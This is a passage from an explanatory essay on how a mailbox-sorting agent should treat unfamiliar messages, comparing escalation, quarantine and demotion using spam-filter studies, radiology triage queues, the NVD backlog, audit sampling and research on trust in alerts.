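At both λ = 9 and λ = 999, the Outlook patterns caught 189 of the 481 spam messages and blocked about 25 legitimate ones. Each blocked legitimate message counts as λ errors, and each missed spam message counts as one. With λ = 9, the total is 9 × 25 + 292, or 517, slightly more than the 481 with no filter. With λ = 999, the total is more than 25,000.

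Naive Bayes looks safe in the last column only because its best version blocked no legitimate mail. Blocking even one legitimate message would have counted as a larger error than letting all the spam through. In the companion study, Naive Bayes beat having no filter at λ = 999 with only one of the 14 vocabulary sizes tested, and only when it used all the training mail. Androutsopoulos and colleagues concluded that Naive Bayes wasn't safe enough to use if the system deleted blocked messages.

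*Stacking classifiers for anti-spam filtering of e-mail* (Sakkis, Androutsopoulos and colleagues, 2001) combined two filters and trained a third to predict when each was reliable. The best ratios rose to 8.60 at λ = 1 and 4.08 at λ = 9. The paper left out λ = 999 because Naive Bayes had been unstable at that value.

These filters are now outdated, and mail from one linguistics list is easier to recognise than most people's mail. But the same arithmetic applies to much better filters. If deleting a legitimate message is 999 times as bad as letting a spam message through, a filter must catch at least 999 spam messages for each legitimate one it deletes to be no worse than having no filter.

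### How much legitimate mail goes missing now

Most public figures on large providers measure something other than quarantine, such as how often messages bounce. Postmastery's *Delivery Benchmark Q4 2024* (2025) reports that Google bounced 0.62% of messages and Outlook 0.22%. Across 15 providers, the rate ranged from 0.03% at the Czech provider Seznam to 4.56% at Mimecast, which filters business mail. An earlier edition, *Email Delivery Benchmark Q1 2024* (2024), explains that the figures are medians across senders and come mainly from companies that send bulk mail with the recipients' consent.

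A bounce rate doesn't measure how much wanted mail users miss, because it includes messages to addresses that no longer exist and excludes messages delivered to the junk folder.

The junk folder may be becoming more important. IBM's *The hidden email crisis that costs companies billions* cites a report by the data company Validity that the number of emails flagged as spam nearly doubled between the first and last quarters of 2024. It also describes OutVoice, a company with four employees, whose messages went to spam, some with phishing alerts. The only remedy its founder knew of was a Google form. However, Validity's figure doesn't show how many of the flagged messages were legitimate.

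People also disagree about which messages are legitimate. Chang, Yih and McCann (*Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail*) studied *grey mail*, which some users reasonably consider spam and others want. They found that even the best possible filter does poorly on such mail unless it accounts for each user's preferences. A provider's overall error rate therefore depends partly on whose judgement it uses.

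### Making an unknown sender retry or reply

Some systems test the sender before they accept or deliver a message. With *greylisting*, the receiving server temporarily refuses the first message from an unknown source. tempmail.ing's *How Modern SMTP Servers Handle Greylisting* explains that a properly configured sending server waits and tries again, and the receiving server then accepts the message. The receiving server also records the source, so later messages should arrive faster. Software that sends spam in bulk may not retry.

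Postmastery's benchmark gives a rough idea of the delays. Comcast deferred 13.56% of messages and had an average delivery time of 26 minutes, while Outlook deferred 0.41% and averaged 8 minutes. Deferrals also have other causes, such as busy servers, so greylisting accounts for only part of these delays. A 26-minute wait could make a login code useless, but it makes no difference to a letter with a ten-day deadline. If a legitimate sender's server never retries, the message is lost and the recipient gets no notice.

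*Challenge-response* requires more of the sender. In *Proper principles for Challenge/Response anti-spam systems*, Templeton describes writing one of the earliest such systems in 1997. When possible spam arrives from someone new, the system holds it and emails the sender a request to prove that a person sent it.

Isacenkova and Balzarotti (2011), in *Measurement and Evaluation of a Real World Deployment*, studied a commercial version in 47 companies over six months. The sender had to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be hard for software. If nobody solved it, the message stayed in quarantine for 30 days, and the recipient could release it from a daily digest.

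Delays were small for mail that eventually reached the inbox. About 94% came from approved senders and arrived immediately. Half of the rest arrived within 30 minutes because the sender solved the puzzle. If the sender hadn't solved it after four hours, they probably never would, and the recipient had to release the message, which typically took between four hours and three days. Only 0.6% of the mail that reached inboxes took more than a day.

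An earlier laboratory study estimated that senders would leave about half of the challenges unsolved. In these companies, nobody opened 94% of the challenges that reached a mail server. The system sent 4.3 million challenges and senders solved 150,809 of them, while recipients released 55,850 messages from the digest. About 27% of the rescued messages therefore came from the digest, and a system that relied on challenges alone would have lost them. Many wanted messages, such as receipts and website notifications, come from software that can't answer a challenge.

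Isacenkova and Balzarotti didn't count the wanted messages that neither side rescued before they expired, so the total loss is unknown.

The challenges also bothered people who had sent nothing. Spammers forge sender addresses, so up to 45% of the challenges may have gone to these people. About once in every 10,000 challenges, one of these people apparently solved the puzzle anyway and let the spam through. Someone attacking a particular person can solve it too. A correct answer shows that somebody was willing to take a few seconds to get the message delivered, which is weak evidence of whether it matters to the recipient.

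### Whether anyone looks at held mail

Virus Bulletin polled more than 1,000 visitors to its website in 2008 and found that 52% regularly checked their spam folder, 26% did so occasionally and 12% never did (*More than 50% of users regularly double-check for false positive spam filtering*, 2008). Readers of a computer security site are probably more careful than most people.

A more recent survey by ZeroBounce, which sells email services, found that 76% of people checked their spam folder and 14% never did. MediaPost's *Boxed Out Of The Inbox* identifies this as the company's 2025 report. However, 25% checked only a few times a year. Someone who checked a 15-day quarantine four times a year, at even intervals, would see at most 60 days' worth of messages, or 16% of the year's total.

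Logs are better evidence of people's habits than self-reports. In *Shades of Gray*, Isacenkova and Balzarotti (2014) recorded what 10,025 users of a challenge-response system did from August 2011 to January 2012. The system quarantined 3,331,349 messages. Users opened 104,273 of them (3.1%) and approved 42,384 (1.3%). The average user had 332 messages held, opened about ten and approved about four.

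The paper also reports an average of five to six messages checked per day. This can't be an average over all users, since that would mean about ten million views in six months. It may cover only the days on which somebody checked.

Users may have reviewed more than 3.1% of the messages, because they could dismiss many from the sender and subject without opening them. The low approval rate is also hard to interpret. Isacenkova and Balzarotti classified 2,000 groups of similar messages by hand and counted 79% as legitimate, mostly marketing and newsletters. The logs don't show whether users left those messages in quarantine because they didn't want them or because they never saw them.

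An approval doesn't prove that the filter was wrong, either. Among groups of messages that users acted on, those sent by networks of infected computers were viewed most, an average of 7.3 times per group, compared with 3.6 for commercial mailings. Users also approved some of this spam. Releasing a phishing message from quarantine is dangerous and reverses a correct decision by the filter.

These habits affect when an agent should choose quarantine. The earlier example assumed a 5% chance that the user would overlook the law firm's letter in a weekly digest, and quarantine was the best choice if the letter's chance of being important was between 0.04% and 5.6%. If the chance of overlooking it is 40%, the expected loss from delay rises from 50 minutes to 400, and the range shrinks to between 0.2% and 0.7%. The minimax-regret argument for quarantine also fails, because quarantine's largest regret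 rises from 2.2 minutes to about 37, compared with 2.95 for escalation. If the chance of overlooking the letter is above about 47%, quarantine is never the best choice.

### Schneider's objection

Fawcett reports a more basic objection from Ken Schneider, chief technology officer of the mail-filtering company BrightMail. If a filter catches even a small amount of legitimate mail, users have to search the spam folder for it, which defeats the purpose of filtering.

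Suppose a filter moves a user's 100 daily spam messages to a folder, along with one legitimate message a month. If the user must not miss that message, they have to look through about 3,000 spam messages to find it. The filter lets the user choose when to do this, which is useful, but it doesn't remove much of the work.

The objection is weaker if the list is short. In the 2011–12 logs, the average user had fewer than two held messages a day. Reading every line at 12 seconds each would have taken about 66 minutes over six months, or roughly 16 minutes for each message the user approved. That is worthwhile if one of the approved messages is a notice of a lawsuit, but not if they are all newsletters.

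But a digest can be short because the system has already discarded messages. In the 2010 deployment, 11.6 million messages came from senders on neither the approved nor the blocked list, and other filters dropped 7.3 million of them before the system sent any challenges. Those messages never appeared in a digest, so nobody could recover a legitimate one.

A digest also has to arrive at the right time. NRoseiTB (2023), in *Microsoft 365 Quarantine Notification-allow frequency per day & transmission times*, asked Microsoft for more control over when notices go out. In the same thread, a company that has to handle medical enquiries within 24 hours replied that notices had twice arrived too late and that it was considering turning quarantine off. Microsoft now offers notices every four hours, which would probably solve this problem, but another user complained in August 2025 that the notices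 were themselves almost at the level of spam.

Listing the messages most likely to be legitimate first can reduce how much a user has to read without sending more notices. Suppose a digest has 100 messages, and the filter gives 20 of them a 5% chance of being legitimate and the other 80 a 0.1% chance. The 20 should contain one legitimate message on average and the 80 only 0.08, so a user who reads just the first 20 lines should find about 93% of the legitimate mail.

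A filter can misclassify a message like the law firm's letter with high confidence, so the agent should also place a message near the top if a novelty detector flags it as unlike past mail, whatever its spam score.

Another way to shorten the list is to remove messages that clearly belong to mass mailings. *Shades of Gray* describes software that grouped messages by subject line and examined how each group was sent. It could classify half of the grey mail, and it wrongly labelled only 0.2% of legitimate groups as spam. A group needed at least 30 similar messages, so a single letter from a law firm would stay on the list. Removing the bulk mail would make an unfamiliar message like that easier to spot.

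A wrongly quarantined message has to be caught before it expires. Microsoft's quarantine page shows each message's expiry date and lets users filter for those that expire today or within two or seven days, but users have to open the page first. o365info, a site for administrators, recommends keeping spam for 30 days instead of the default 15. Check Point's *Enhanced Retention for Emails Quarantined by Microsoft* reports that users can take a while to notice a missing message and that some customers miss the deadline for restoring it. Check Point sells storage for up to 180 days.

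Longer storage helps only if something alerts the user to the letter, such as a call from the law firm. A warning shortly before the quarantine expires would also do this, but it has to come before the deadline in the message too. With a 15-day quarantine, a warning on day 14 would reach the user four days after the law firm's deadline.

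## Demoting by default, and checking what was demoted

Even a short digest takes time to read, and a designer may decide that some unfamiliar items aren't worth that time. The agent then ranks them low and doesn't ask anyone to check them. There are good arguments for this, but the agent usually gets no evidence of the important items it misses as a result.

### The case for demotion

Most unfamiliar items don't matter. If 1,000 arrive in a day and 10 are important, showing all of them to a person produces 99 false alarms for every useful interruption. Reviewing them also takes the person's time, usually away from familiar items whose importance the agent can estimate.

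Senders can also exploit an agent that promotes whatever it doesn't recognise. A marketer would only need a new phone number or unusual wording for each message. A rule that favours known contacts is harder to exploit, because the sender has to build a relationship with the user or break into the account of someone who has one.

Finally, the sender of an urgent message may try again. In the earlier model, the agent should demote the law firm's letter only if its chance of being important is below b/(M − D), or 0.04%. Suppose that nine out of ten senders of important letters would phone or write again in time. The loss from demotion (M) then falls from 500 minutes to 50, and the loss from delay in a digest (D) from 50 to 5, so the threshold rises tenfold to 0.2/45, or 0.44%.

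This argument is weaker than it looks for email, because a demoted message doesn't bounce, so the sender may assume the user is thinking it over. Persistence is also a poor sign of importance, since marketing software may send ten reminders and an old friend with bad news may write only once.

### Gmail's AI Inbox

AI Inbox is a view in Gmail that picks out tasks and summarises what the user should know. Google announced it in January 2026 and gave it first to a group of testers. To identify important people, it considers the user's contacts list, how often the user emails someone, and the relationships it can infer from messages.

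A stranger does badly on all three. The law firm isn't a contact, and the user has never written to it. If the user's brother had emailed about the solicitors instead of phoning, the software might have linked the firm to his email.

A message's content can partly make up for an unknown sender. Google's examples of items that should rise to the top include a bill due tomorrow and a dentist's reminder, so a letter with a ten-day deadline might also qualify. Google doesn't explain how it weighs a deadline against an unknown sender.

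In *Google’s guru of Gmail says there are 3 different types* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Gmail's head of product, Blake Barnes, says users' trust "can be lost very quickly". He describes two safeguards for Gmail's AI features: large sets of test cases, and citations that let users check an AI-written answer against the original email. Citations help users find errors in what the software shows, but they can't reveal an email it left out.

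### Apple's message screening and the political campaigns

Apple's setting for unknown senders moves their texts to a separate list. It is off by default in iOS 26, except for people who had turned on the older filter in iOS 18. Users can choose which kinds of message may still notify them: time-sensitive, personal, transactions and promotions. In most countries, messages from unknown senders notify users by default.

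A sender can't leave the list by writing repeatedly. Filtering stops only when the user marks the sender as known or has replied three times. This keeps out persistent marketers, but the user will miss real news from a stranger unless they open the list.

9to5Mac's *iOS 26’s new Messages feature has political fundraisers freaking out* quotes a July 2025 memo from the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), which raises money for Republican candidates for the US Senate. The committee warned, while iOS 26 was still in public testing, that the phone would treat political texts as spam by default and hide them without an alert. It estimated that it could lose more than $25 million and that Republicans as a whole could lose over $500 million.

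The memo was wrong about the default. The first version of 9to5Mac's story had the same error because the reporter had used the older filter, so the new one was already on. The phone also separates suspected spam from other texts from unknown senders. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 won’t actually cost political fundraisers half a billion dollars* argues that this could help campaigns, since people who use the filter can read legitimate texts without phishing attempts mixed in.

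The estimate depends heavily on how many people turn on the filter. According to the memo, 70% of small donations come by text and 60% of US mobile devices are iPhones. If donors use the same phones as everyone else, texts to iPhones bring in about 42% of small donations. If a tenth of iPhone users turned on the filter and stopped giving by text, campaigns would lose about 4% of small donations.

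The campaigns did have a reasonable complaint about strangers, expressed in the memo as "How will a voter reply if they never get the message?" Election-day reminders are also time-sensitive, as noted in the memo. A fundraiser can ask again next week, but a reminder to vote is useless the day after the election. The phone's time-sensitive category might let such a reminder through, but that would also give campaigns a reason to make fundraising texts sound urgent.

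9to5Mac welcomed the filter and expected it to affect both political parties and commercial brands. That seems a fair reading, since the filter treats a campaign like any other unknown sender. Whether this is a fault depends on how much the recipient wants to hear from unknown senders.

### What reordering does to a radiologist's queue

Hospitals provide better evidence of what happens to items at the bottom of a queue. Radiologists traditionally read scans in order of arrival. AI triage software checks scans for one dangerous condition and moves those that may show it to the front. US regulators have cleared more than 87 such products.

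Researchers at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) worked out the effect on waiting times. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, give the average wait of patients who have the condition as

W = Se × W₊ + (1 − Se) × W₋

where Se is the share of these patients whom the software flags, W₊ is the wait for a flagged scan and W₋ is the wait for an unflagged one. In their main example, 10% of patients have the condition. The software flags 95% of them, along with 11% of everyone else. One radiologist takes an average of 10 minutes per scan and breaks off to read a flagged scan as soon as it arrives. If scans take up 80% of the radiologist's time, the standard queueing formulas give these waits:

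| Scan | Average wait, including interruptions |
|---|---|
| Any scan, without the software | 40 minutes |
| Flagged | 1.8 minutes |
| Not flagged | 49 minutes |

Patients with the condition wait about 4 minutes on average, 36 minutes less than without the software. The paper also mentions a saving of about an hour at this workload, but that is longer than the whole wait without the software. The average wait for all patients is still 40 minutes because the software only changes the order in which scans are read. The software fails to flag one in 20 patients with the condition, and they wait 9 minutes longer than they would without it. If scans take up 95% of the radiologist's time, these unflagged patients wait 235 minutes instead of 190.

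Unfamiliar items resemble medical conditions that no software looks for. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), also from the FDA, modelled a queue with three kinds of stroke. One program looked for blocked arteries and another for subdural haemorrhage, a type of bleeding around the brain. Neither looked for subarachnoid haemorrhage, another type of bleeding, which the model ranked as more urgent than the subdural kind. Patients with the first two conditions waited less, while patients with subarachnoid haemorrhage waited significantly longer. The few who benefited were those whose scans the subdural program flagged by mistake.

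A mailbox agent with good detectors for bills, appointments and messages from the boss would treat the law firm's letter the same way. Each new detector moves more items ahead of those no detector recognises.

Mastrianni and colleagues had no hospital data to confirm their model, and most measured results cover only the patients the software is meant to help. In *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (2025), Thompson, Fergus and colleagues studied scans for blood clots in the lungs at a Chicago hospital. For patients who had a clot, the average time to a report fell from 68.9 to 46.7 minutes during working hours. Outside working hours, it fell only from 44.8 to 42.0 minutes, which could easily be chance. The study doesn't report how long other patients waited.

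Other studies found larger effects for scans that nobody had marked as urgent. One study in *Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence for Abnormality Detection in High-volume Neuroimaging* found that the median time to a report on flagged, non-urgent head scans fell from 512 minutes to 19. In *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist*, radiologists opened flagged outpatient head scans after a median of 35 minutes and unflagged ones after 326. Without figures from before the software was installed, we can't tell how much of that gap comes from delaying unflagged scans. The software found 88.4% of the brain haemorrhages, so roughly one in nine would have been among the unflagged scans.

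*Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* cites a review of 38 studies in which software that reordered the list of scans cut reporting times by 43.7%, compared with 7.6% for software that only showed an alert. The paper lists how to handle wrongly demoted scans as an open question.

### A limit on waiting

One answer is to limit how long any scan can wait. Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, simulated about a million chest X-rays using data from a Hamburg hospital. In one version, any X-ray that had waited too long moved to the front, whatever the software thought of it. These are the times to a report for patients with a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung:

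| Order of reading | Average | Longest |
|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 80.1 minutes | 890 minutes |
| AI ranking | 35.6 minutes | 1,178 minutes |
| AI ranking with a waiting limit | 38.5 minutes | 979 minutes |

The AI ranking more than halved the average wait, but the longest wait rose by almost five hours because the software missed some patients and put them last. The limit removed about two thirds of that increase and added only 3 minutes to the average. Adjusting the software to miss fewer patients didn't help, because it then raised so many false alarms that the longest wait was 1,293 minutes.

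A waiting limit in effect turns demotion into quarantine, since the item comes up for review by a known time. The limit works in radiology because someone eventually reads every scan. In a mailbox where the user never reaches the bottom of the list, it would bring back the work that demotion was meant to save.

The agent can also save enough time to make up for the delay. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in a Singapore hospital in which eight radiologists read 1,054 chest X-rays in order of arrival, and again at least four weeks later with AI ranking and AI-drafted reports. The average time from the start of a session to a finished report fell from 711 to 42 minutes for critical X-rays and from 826 to 88 minutes for normal ones. Reordering alone can't speed up every group,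 so the drafting must account for much of the gain.

### A public backlog of software flaws

The US National Vulnerability Database lists publicly known security flaws in software. Its staff used to add details such as severity scores and affected products to every entry, which helped security teams decide what to fix first. NIST (2026), which runs the database, reports that submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. In 2025 it added details to nearly 42,000 entries, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind the number of submissions.

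Since April 15, 2026, NIST has put most of its effort into certain groups of software flaws. SecurityWeek lists three: flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, flaws in software federal agencies use, and flaws in software a presidential order defines as critical. NIST still lists the rest in its vulnerability database, but labels them "lowest priority" and sets no date for further work. It also moved backlogged entries published before March 1, 2026 to a "Not Scheduled" category.

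This is demotion by default, although NIST is unusually open about it. It says that its criteria may overlook some high-impact flaws, and it invites people to email requests for details on any entry. But whoever emails must already suspect that the flaw matters, which is hard to judge without those details. The criteria also favour widely used software, so a serious flaw in a program that only a few hospitals use could go without details until attackers exploit it.

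The pressure has grown since then. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, reports that more than 100,000 flaws had been disclosed that year by mid-November. If NIST only matched its 2025 record, it would add details to fewer than half of them. Poireault (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*, reports that the agency is asking for ideas on adapting the database to AI-powered research.

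Abdullahi argues that security teams need to know more than a flaw's severity score. They also need to know whether attackers are exploiting it, whether their own systems are exposed and what an attack would do to the business. No central database can supply the last two, because they depend on the organisation. Companies demote flaws as well. A survey of 214 experts found that nearly half of large firms close or shelve findings they haven't confirmed (Zorz, 2026, *Nearly half of big firms shelve or close vulnerability findings*).

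### Why the agent doesn't learn from its misses

An agent that learns from how people handle the items it shows them gets no such feedback on the items it demotes. Suppose 10% of first letters from law firms matter. The agent shows the user five of them, and by chance none matters, which happens 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The agent concludes that these letters don't matter and demotes all later ones, so it never sees another result and its estimate of how many matter stays at zero.

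The opposite mistake corrects itself. If the first two letters happen to be important, the agent overestimates the importance of the rest and keeps showing them, and the user's reactions bring the estimate down. So over time, the agent tends to correct its false alarms but not its misses. Saketos and colleagues avoid this with the pessimistic estimates described earlier.

Many agents make the problem worse by treating unopened messages as unwanted. Users are less likely to open a demoted message, and when they don't, the agent ranks the next similar one even lower.

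### Apple tasting

Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (2000) studied this problem in *Apple Tasting*. A learner accepts or rejects items one at a time and gets *one-sided feedback*, meaning it finds out whether an item was good only by accepting it, just as someone has to bite an apple to know how it tastes. The paper shows how to convert a learner that needs feedback on every item into one that needs it only on the items it accepts.

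One way to do this is to look at each item that the learner would reject with a small probability p. Suppose the original learner would miss at most M important items before learning to recognise them all. Over T items, the random looks cause at most pT extra false alarms. Each of the M lessons takes at most 1/p misses on average, because the learner has to happen to look at an example. If a miss is λ times as bad as a false alarm, the extra cost is at most

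pT + λM/p

The upper bound on the average combined harm from wasted looks and missed items is smallest when the probability of looking, p, is √(λM/T). With 10,000 items (T), four lessons to learn (M) and misses 25 times as bad as false alarms (λ), p is 10%. On average, the agent then wastes up to 1,000 looks and misses up to 40 important items. If it never looked, it could keep missing the same kind of item indefinitely.

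The best p falls as T grows, so an agent that will run four times as long can look half as often. But the calculation assumes that there are only a few lessons and that each applies to later items. If every important letter is unlike the others, an agent that finds one through a random look can handle that letter better but learns little about the next.

### Selective labels

One-sided feedback also makes it hard to evaluate an agent. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with bail. A judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, and only released defendants can abscond, so the data can't show whether jailed defendants would have done so. It also isn't safe to assume that jailed defendants resemble released ones with similar records, because the judge may have noticed something in court that nobody wrote down.

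Their solution, called *contraction*, uses differences in how strict judges are. Suppose a court assigns cases more or less at random, and one judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants while a stricter one releases 80. An evaluator has the software choose the ten riskiest of the first judge's 90 to jail. The outcomes of the remaining 80 are known, so the evaluator can compare them with the outcomes of the stricter judge's 80.

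A security team could do something similar by randomly assigning low-ranked alerts to analysts who open different shares of them. The team would still learn nothing about alerts that even the most thorough analyst would not open.

Nobody can find out what a jailed defendant would have done if released, but a person can usually open a demoted email and see whether it mattered. An organisation can therefore get the missing labels by checking some of the demoted items.

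### How many items to check

An *audit sample* is a set of demoted items that a person checks for misses. The items have to be chosen at random, because if staff check only the highest-ranked ones, or those that somebody complained about, the result doesn't describe the rest.

Suppose that a share m of demoted items is important. The chance that n random items include no important ones is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for m gives

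m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a check of n items finds nothing important, the miss rate is at most 3/n, with 95% confidence. If the true rate were higher, a sample of this size would include at least one important item more than 95% of the time. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% requires checking about 3,000 items and finding nothing important.

Finding one important item raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so the same 3,000 checks would show only that the rate is below 0.16%. These limits also assume that the reviewer recognises every important item. If the reviewer notices only 80% of them, showing a rate below 0.1% takes 3,750 checks with no important items found.

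Under the cost model, demoting letters like the law firm's was worthwhile only if fewer than 0.04% of them mattered. Confirming a rate that low takes about 6,750 checks without finding a letter that mattered. If nine in ten senders would try again, the threshold rises to 0.44% and about 675 such checks are enough.

These numbers are manageable for a company but not for one person. At 12 seconds each, 3,000 checks take ten hours, and someone who gets 700 emails a week would have to check every one for a month. An email provider could instead ask 3,000 users to check one demoted message each. The users would be better judges of importance than the provider's staff, though a few of them could still have a high miss rate even if the average is low.

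A small audit also finds few of the important items that were demoted. If staff check 3% of demoted items, they rescue about 3% of them. The main benefit comes from using the audit's results to change the ranking.

### Checking more of the unfamiliar items

A simple random sample contains few unfamiliar items, although the agent is most likely to misjudge these. *Stratified sampling* divides the items into groups and samples each group separately. Suppose an agent has demoted 100,000 items and a novelty detector marks 2,000 of them as unfamiliar. The table shows three ways to divide 3,000 checks between the familiar and unfamiliar items, and the upper limit on each group's miss rate if the checks find no misses.

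| Method | Unfamiliar items checked | Limit | Familiar items checked | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 60 | 5% | about 2,940 | 0.10% |
| Moderate emphasis | 500 | 0.6% | 2,500 | 0.12% |
| Equal numbers | 1,500 | 0.2% | 1,500 | 0.2% |

The middle row provides much more information about unfamiliar items and loses very little about familiar ones. If the designer expects about 1% of unfamiliar items and 0.01% of familiar ones to matter, it is also close to the best division for estimating the total number of misses. A standard formula for the best division allocates checks in proportion to each group's size multiplied by √(m(1 − m)), where m is the group's expected miss rate.

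An estimate that combines the groups must weight each one by its true size. Suppose the equally divided sample contains 15 important items, all of them unfamiliar. Dividing 15 by 3,000 gives 0.5%, which would mean 500 misses among the 100,000 items. But the 15 came from the 1,500 unfamiliar items sampled, a rate of 1%, so the best estimate is 20 misses among the 2,000 unfamiliar items.

Audits check items that have already been demoted, while the reserved reviews described earlier give unfamiliar items a share of reviewers' time before anyone demotes them. One set of checks can serve both purposes if staff choose the items at random and check them soon enough to act on what they find.

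### When demotion is defensible

Demotion is easiest to justify when even the worst miss would do little harm. Low average harm isn't enough, because one lawsuit can outweigh thousands of unread sales pitches. An agent that can't judge the stakes of an unfamiliar item from its content may be able to judge them from where the item arrived. If the user gives one email address only to online shops, missing an odd message there is unlikely to lose them more than a refund. The law firm's letter came to the user's main address, where missing a message could mean losing a house.

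The sender should also be able to try again before the harm occurs, and should have some reason to do so. A shop with a question about a delivery will probably send another message. A patient whose scan is at the bottom of the list can't do anything about it, so radiology needs a limit on how long a scan can wait. NIST's email address helps only people who already suspect a flaw.

Someone has to do the audit, and the overworked teams that are most likely to demote items are also the least likely to have ten hours to check them. A designer can allow for this by making demotion depend on the audit. If nobody has completed one in the past month, the agent could go back to putting unfamiliar items in a digest.

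## How users learn to trust each policy

Users who delegate sorting to an agent have to decide how closely to check its work. Rereading everything it sets aside saves no time, but without any checking, they may learn of a miss only when it does harm. The right amount of checking depends on how good the agent is, which most users have to judge from the mistakes they happen to see.

*Calibrated trust* is trust that matches what a system can do. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (explainable AI), distinguish trust, the user's willingness to depend on a system, from trustworthiness, a property of the system. More trust is therefore not always better. A user who trusts a poor agent too much misses letters that it wrongly set aside. Too little trust in a good agent leaves the user rereading mail that was sorted correctly.

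People's stated trust only roughly predicts their behaviour. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, an experiment with an automated adviser, the correlation between people's stated trust and how often they followed the advice was 0.45. Differences in stated trust therefore accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in behaviour. For this reason, many researchers measure behaviour directly.

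### Compliance and reliance

*Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler) distinguishes two responses to a warning system. *Compliance* is the tendency to do what an alert calls for, and *reliance* is the tendency to take no action when there is no alert. A mailbox user complies by opening a notification promptly and relies on the agent by leaving low-ranked mail unread.

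The distinction between compliance and reliance came out of an earlier experiment. In *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings* (2001), Meyer had students judge visual signals in a simulated production plant with help from a warning indicator. The students improved with practice and partly adjusted to how informative the indicator was, but they kept responding to uninformative warnings until the end. Meyer returned to the distinction in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, which also considers how people ought to respond to warnings. In principle, compliance should depend on how often alerts are real, and reliance on how often silence means that nothing is wrong, so false alarms would reduce only compliance and misses would reduce only reliance.

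Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. The students followed a moving target with a joystick while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge, and pressed a key if the gauge left its safe range, which happened in 40 of the 80 trials. One group had no help, and the other three had voice alerts whose error rates differed between groups.

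| Alert | Failures announced | False alarms | Alerts that were real | Silent trials with no failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 40 of 40 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 of 40 | 32 | 56% | 100% |
| Prone to misses | 8 of 40 | 0 | 100% | 56% |

The two imperfect alerts were each right in 60% of trials, and the students knew which kind of error to expect. With the alert that was prone to false alarms, silence always meant that nothing had failed, so students had no reason to look at the gauge until they heard a voice. But in trials where the alert stayed silent, they followed the target much less accurately than students with the perfect alert. They were apparently checking the gauge anyway, so false alarms had reduced their reliance as well as their compliance.

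Misses seemed to reduce only reliance. Students whose alert was prone to misses agreed with it every time it correctly announced a failure. They also caught 95% of the failures it missed, though watching the gauge seems to have made them worse at following the target.

Researchers call it the *cry-wolf effect* when false alarms make people respond to alerts more slowly or ignore them. The students still paid attention to the voice. They accepted 93% of the real alerts and rejected about two thirds of the false ones, which they could do because they could see the gauge. But they detected failures less accurately than students with no alert, and less accurately than those whose alert missed most failures. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms damage overall performance more than misses do.

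The groups had only eight students each, and few real systems raise a false alarm on 80% of normal occasions. Other evidence is mixed. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, people used road-hazard warnings less when some were false alarms. But the paper also cites simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally often at different false-alarm rates. In one study, false alarms helped because drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed something.

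Loss of reliance is the main concern for a mailbox agent that escalates every unfamiliar item, because most of its alerts would be false alarms. If users respond as the students did, they will also start checking their low-ranked mail, even though the agent has already shown them everything it was unsure about. The students worked for only about 50 minutes, so this can happen without the fatigue that overloaded security analysts experience.

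### When people judge misses more harshly

People sometimes mind misses more than false alarms. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, Müller (2025) showed participants sequences of ten images of people near railway tracks, with red marks covering everyone a simulated AI had supposedly detected. In the experiment comparing the two kinds of error, 33 participants rated the AI from 0 to 100. Its average rating was 95.1 when it made no errors, 78.8 when it marked an object as a person, and 65.3 when it missed someone.

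The low score for misses came largely from the dangerous ones. The AI's average rating was 38.3 when it missed a person on the tracks just ahead of the train, but 80.1 when the person was far away and off the tracks. Among errors off the tracks, participants rated misses lower than false alarms only when the person was less than 40 metres away. Beyond that, there was no clear difference. Müller had told participants that the AI could only detect people and could not assess danger, but they still rated it lower for dangerous misses.

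The number of errors mattered less. Ratings fell when an error affected three images instead of two, but hardly changed between three and ten. Participants rated a whole sequence with a miss at 65.3, although their ratings for its individual images averaged 76.1. One serious miss may therefore affect a user's opinion of an agent more than its error rate does.

Müller's results don't directly contradict those of Dixon and colleagues, because Müller measured opinions of an AI, whereas Dixon and colleagues measured how well people worked with one. Müller's participants also saw the original image beside the marked one, so they could see every miss. Mailbox users get no such comparison. They would probably judge an agent very harshly for burying a message about a lawsuit, but only once they knew about it.

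### What each policy lets the user see

Suppose a user gets five unfamiliar emails a week, or 260 a year, and four of those 260 matter. The table uses the losses from the earlier example: 3 minutes for an interruption, 12 seconds for a line in a weekly digest, and an average of 50 minutes if an important email goes to the digest or 500 if the agent demotes it.

| Policy | Errors the user sees | Errors that can stay hidden | Expected loss in a year |
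|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate | 256 pointless interruptions | none, if the user reads the alerts | 780 minutes |
| Quarantine | unimportant lines, if the user opens the digest | important letters in unopened digests | 252 minutes |
| Demote | none until a letter turns up or does harm | up to four buried letters | 2,000 minutes |

A user who judged the agent by its visible errors would prefer demotion, although it is the worst of the three policies. Escalation annoys the user almost every day. Demotion may look perfect for months, and when the user misses a deadline because of it, they may blame the law firm or the postal service before suspecting the mail agent.

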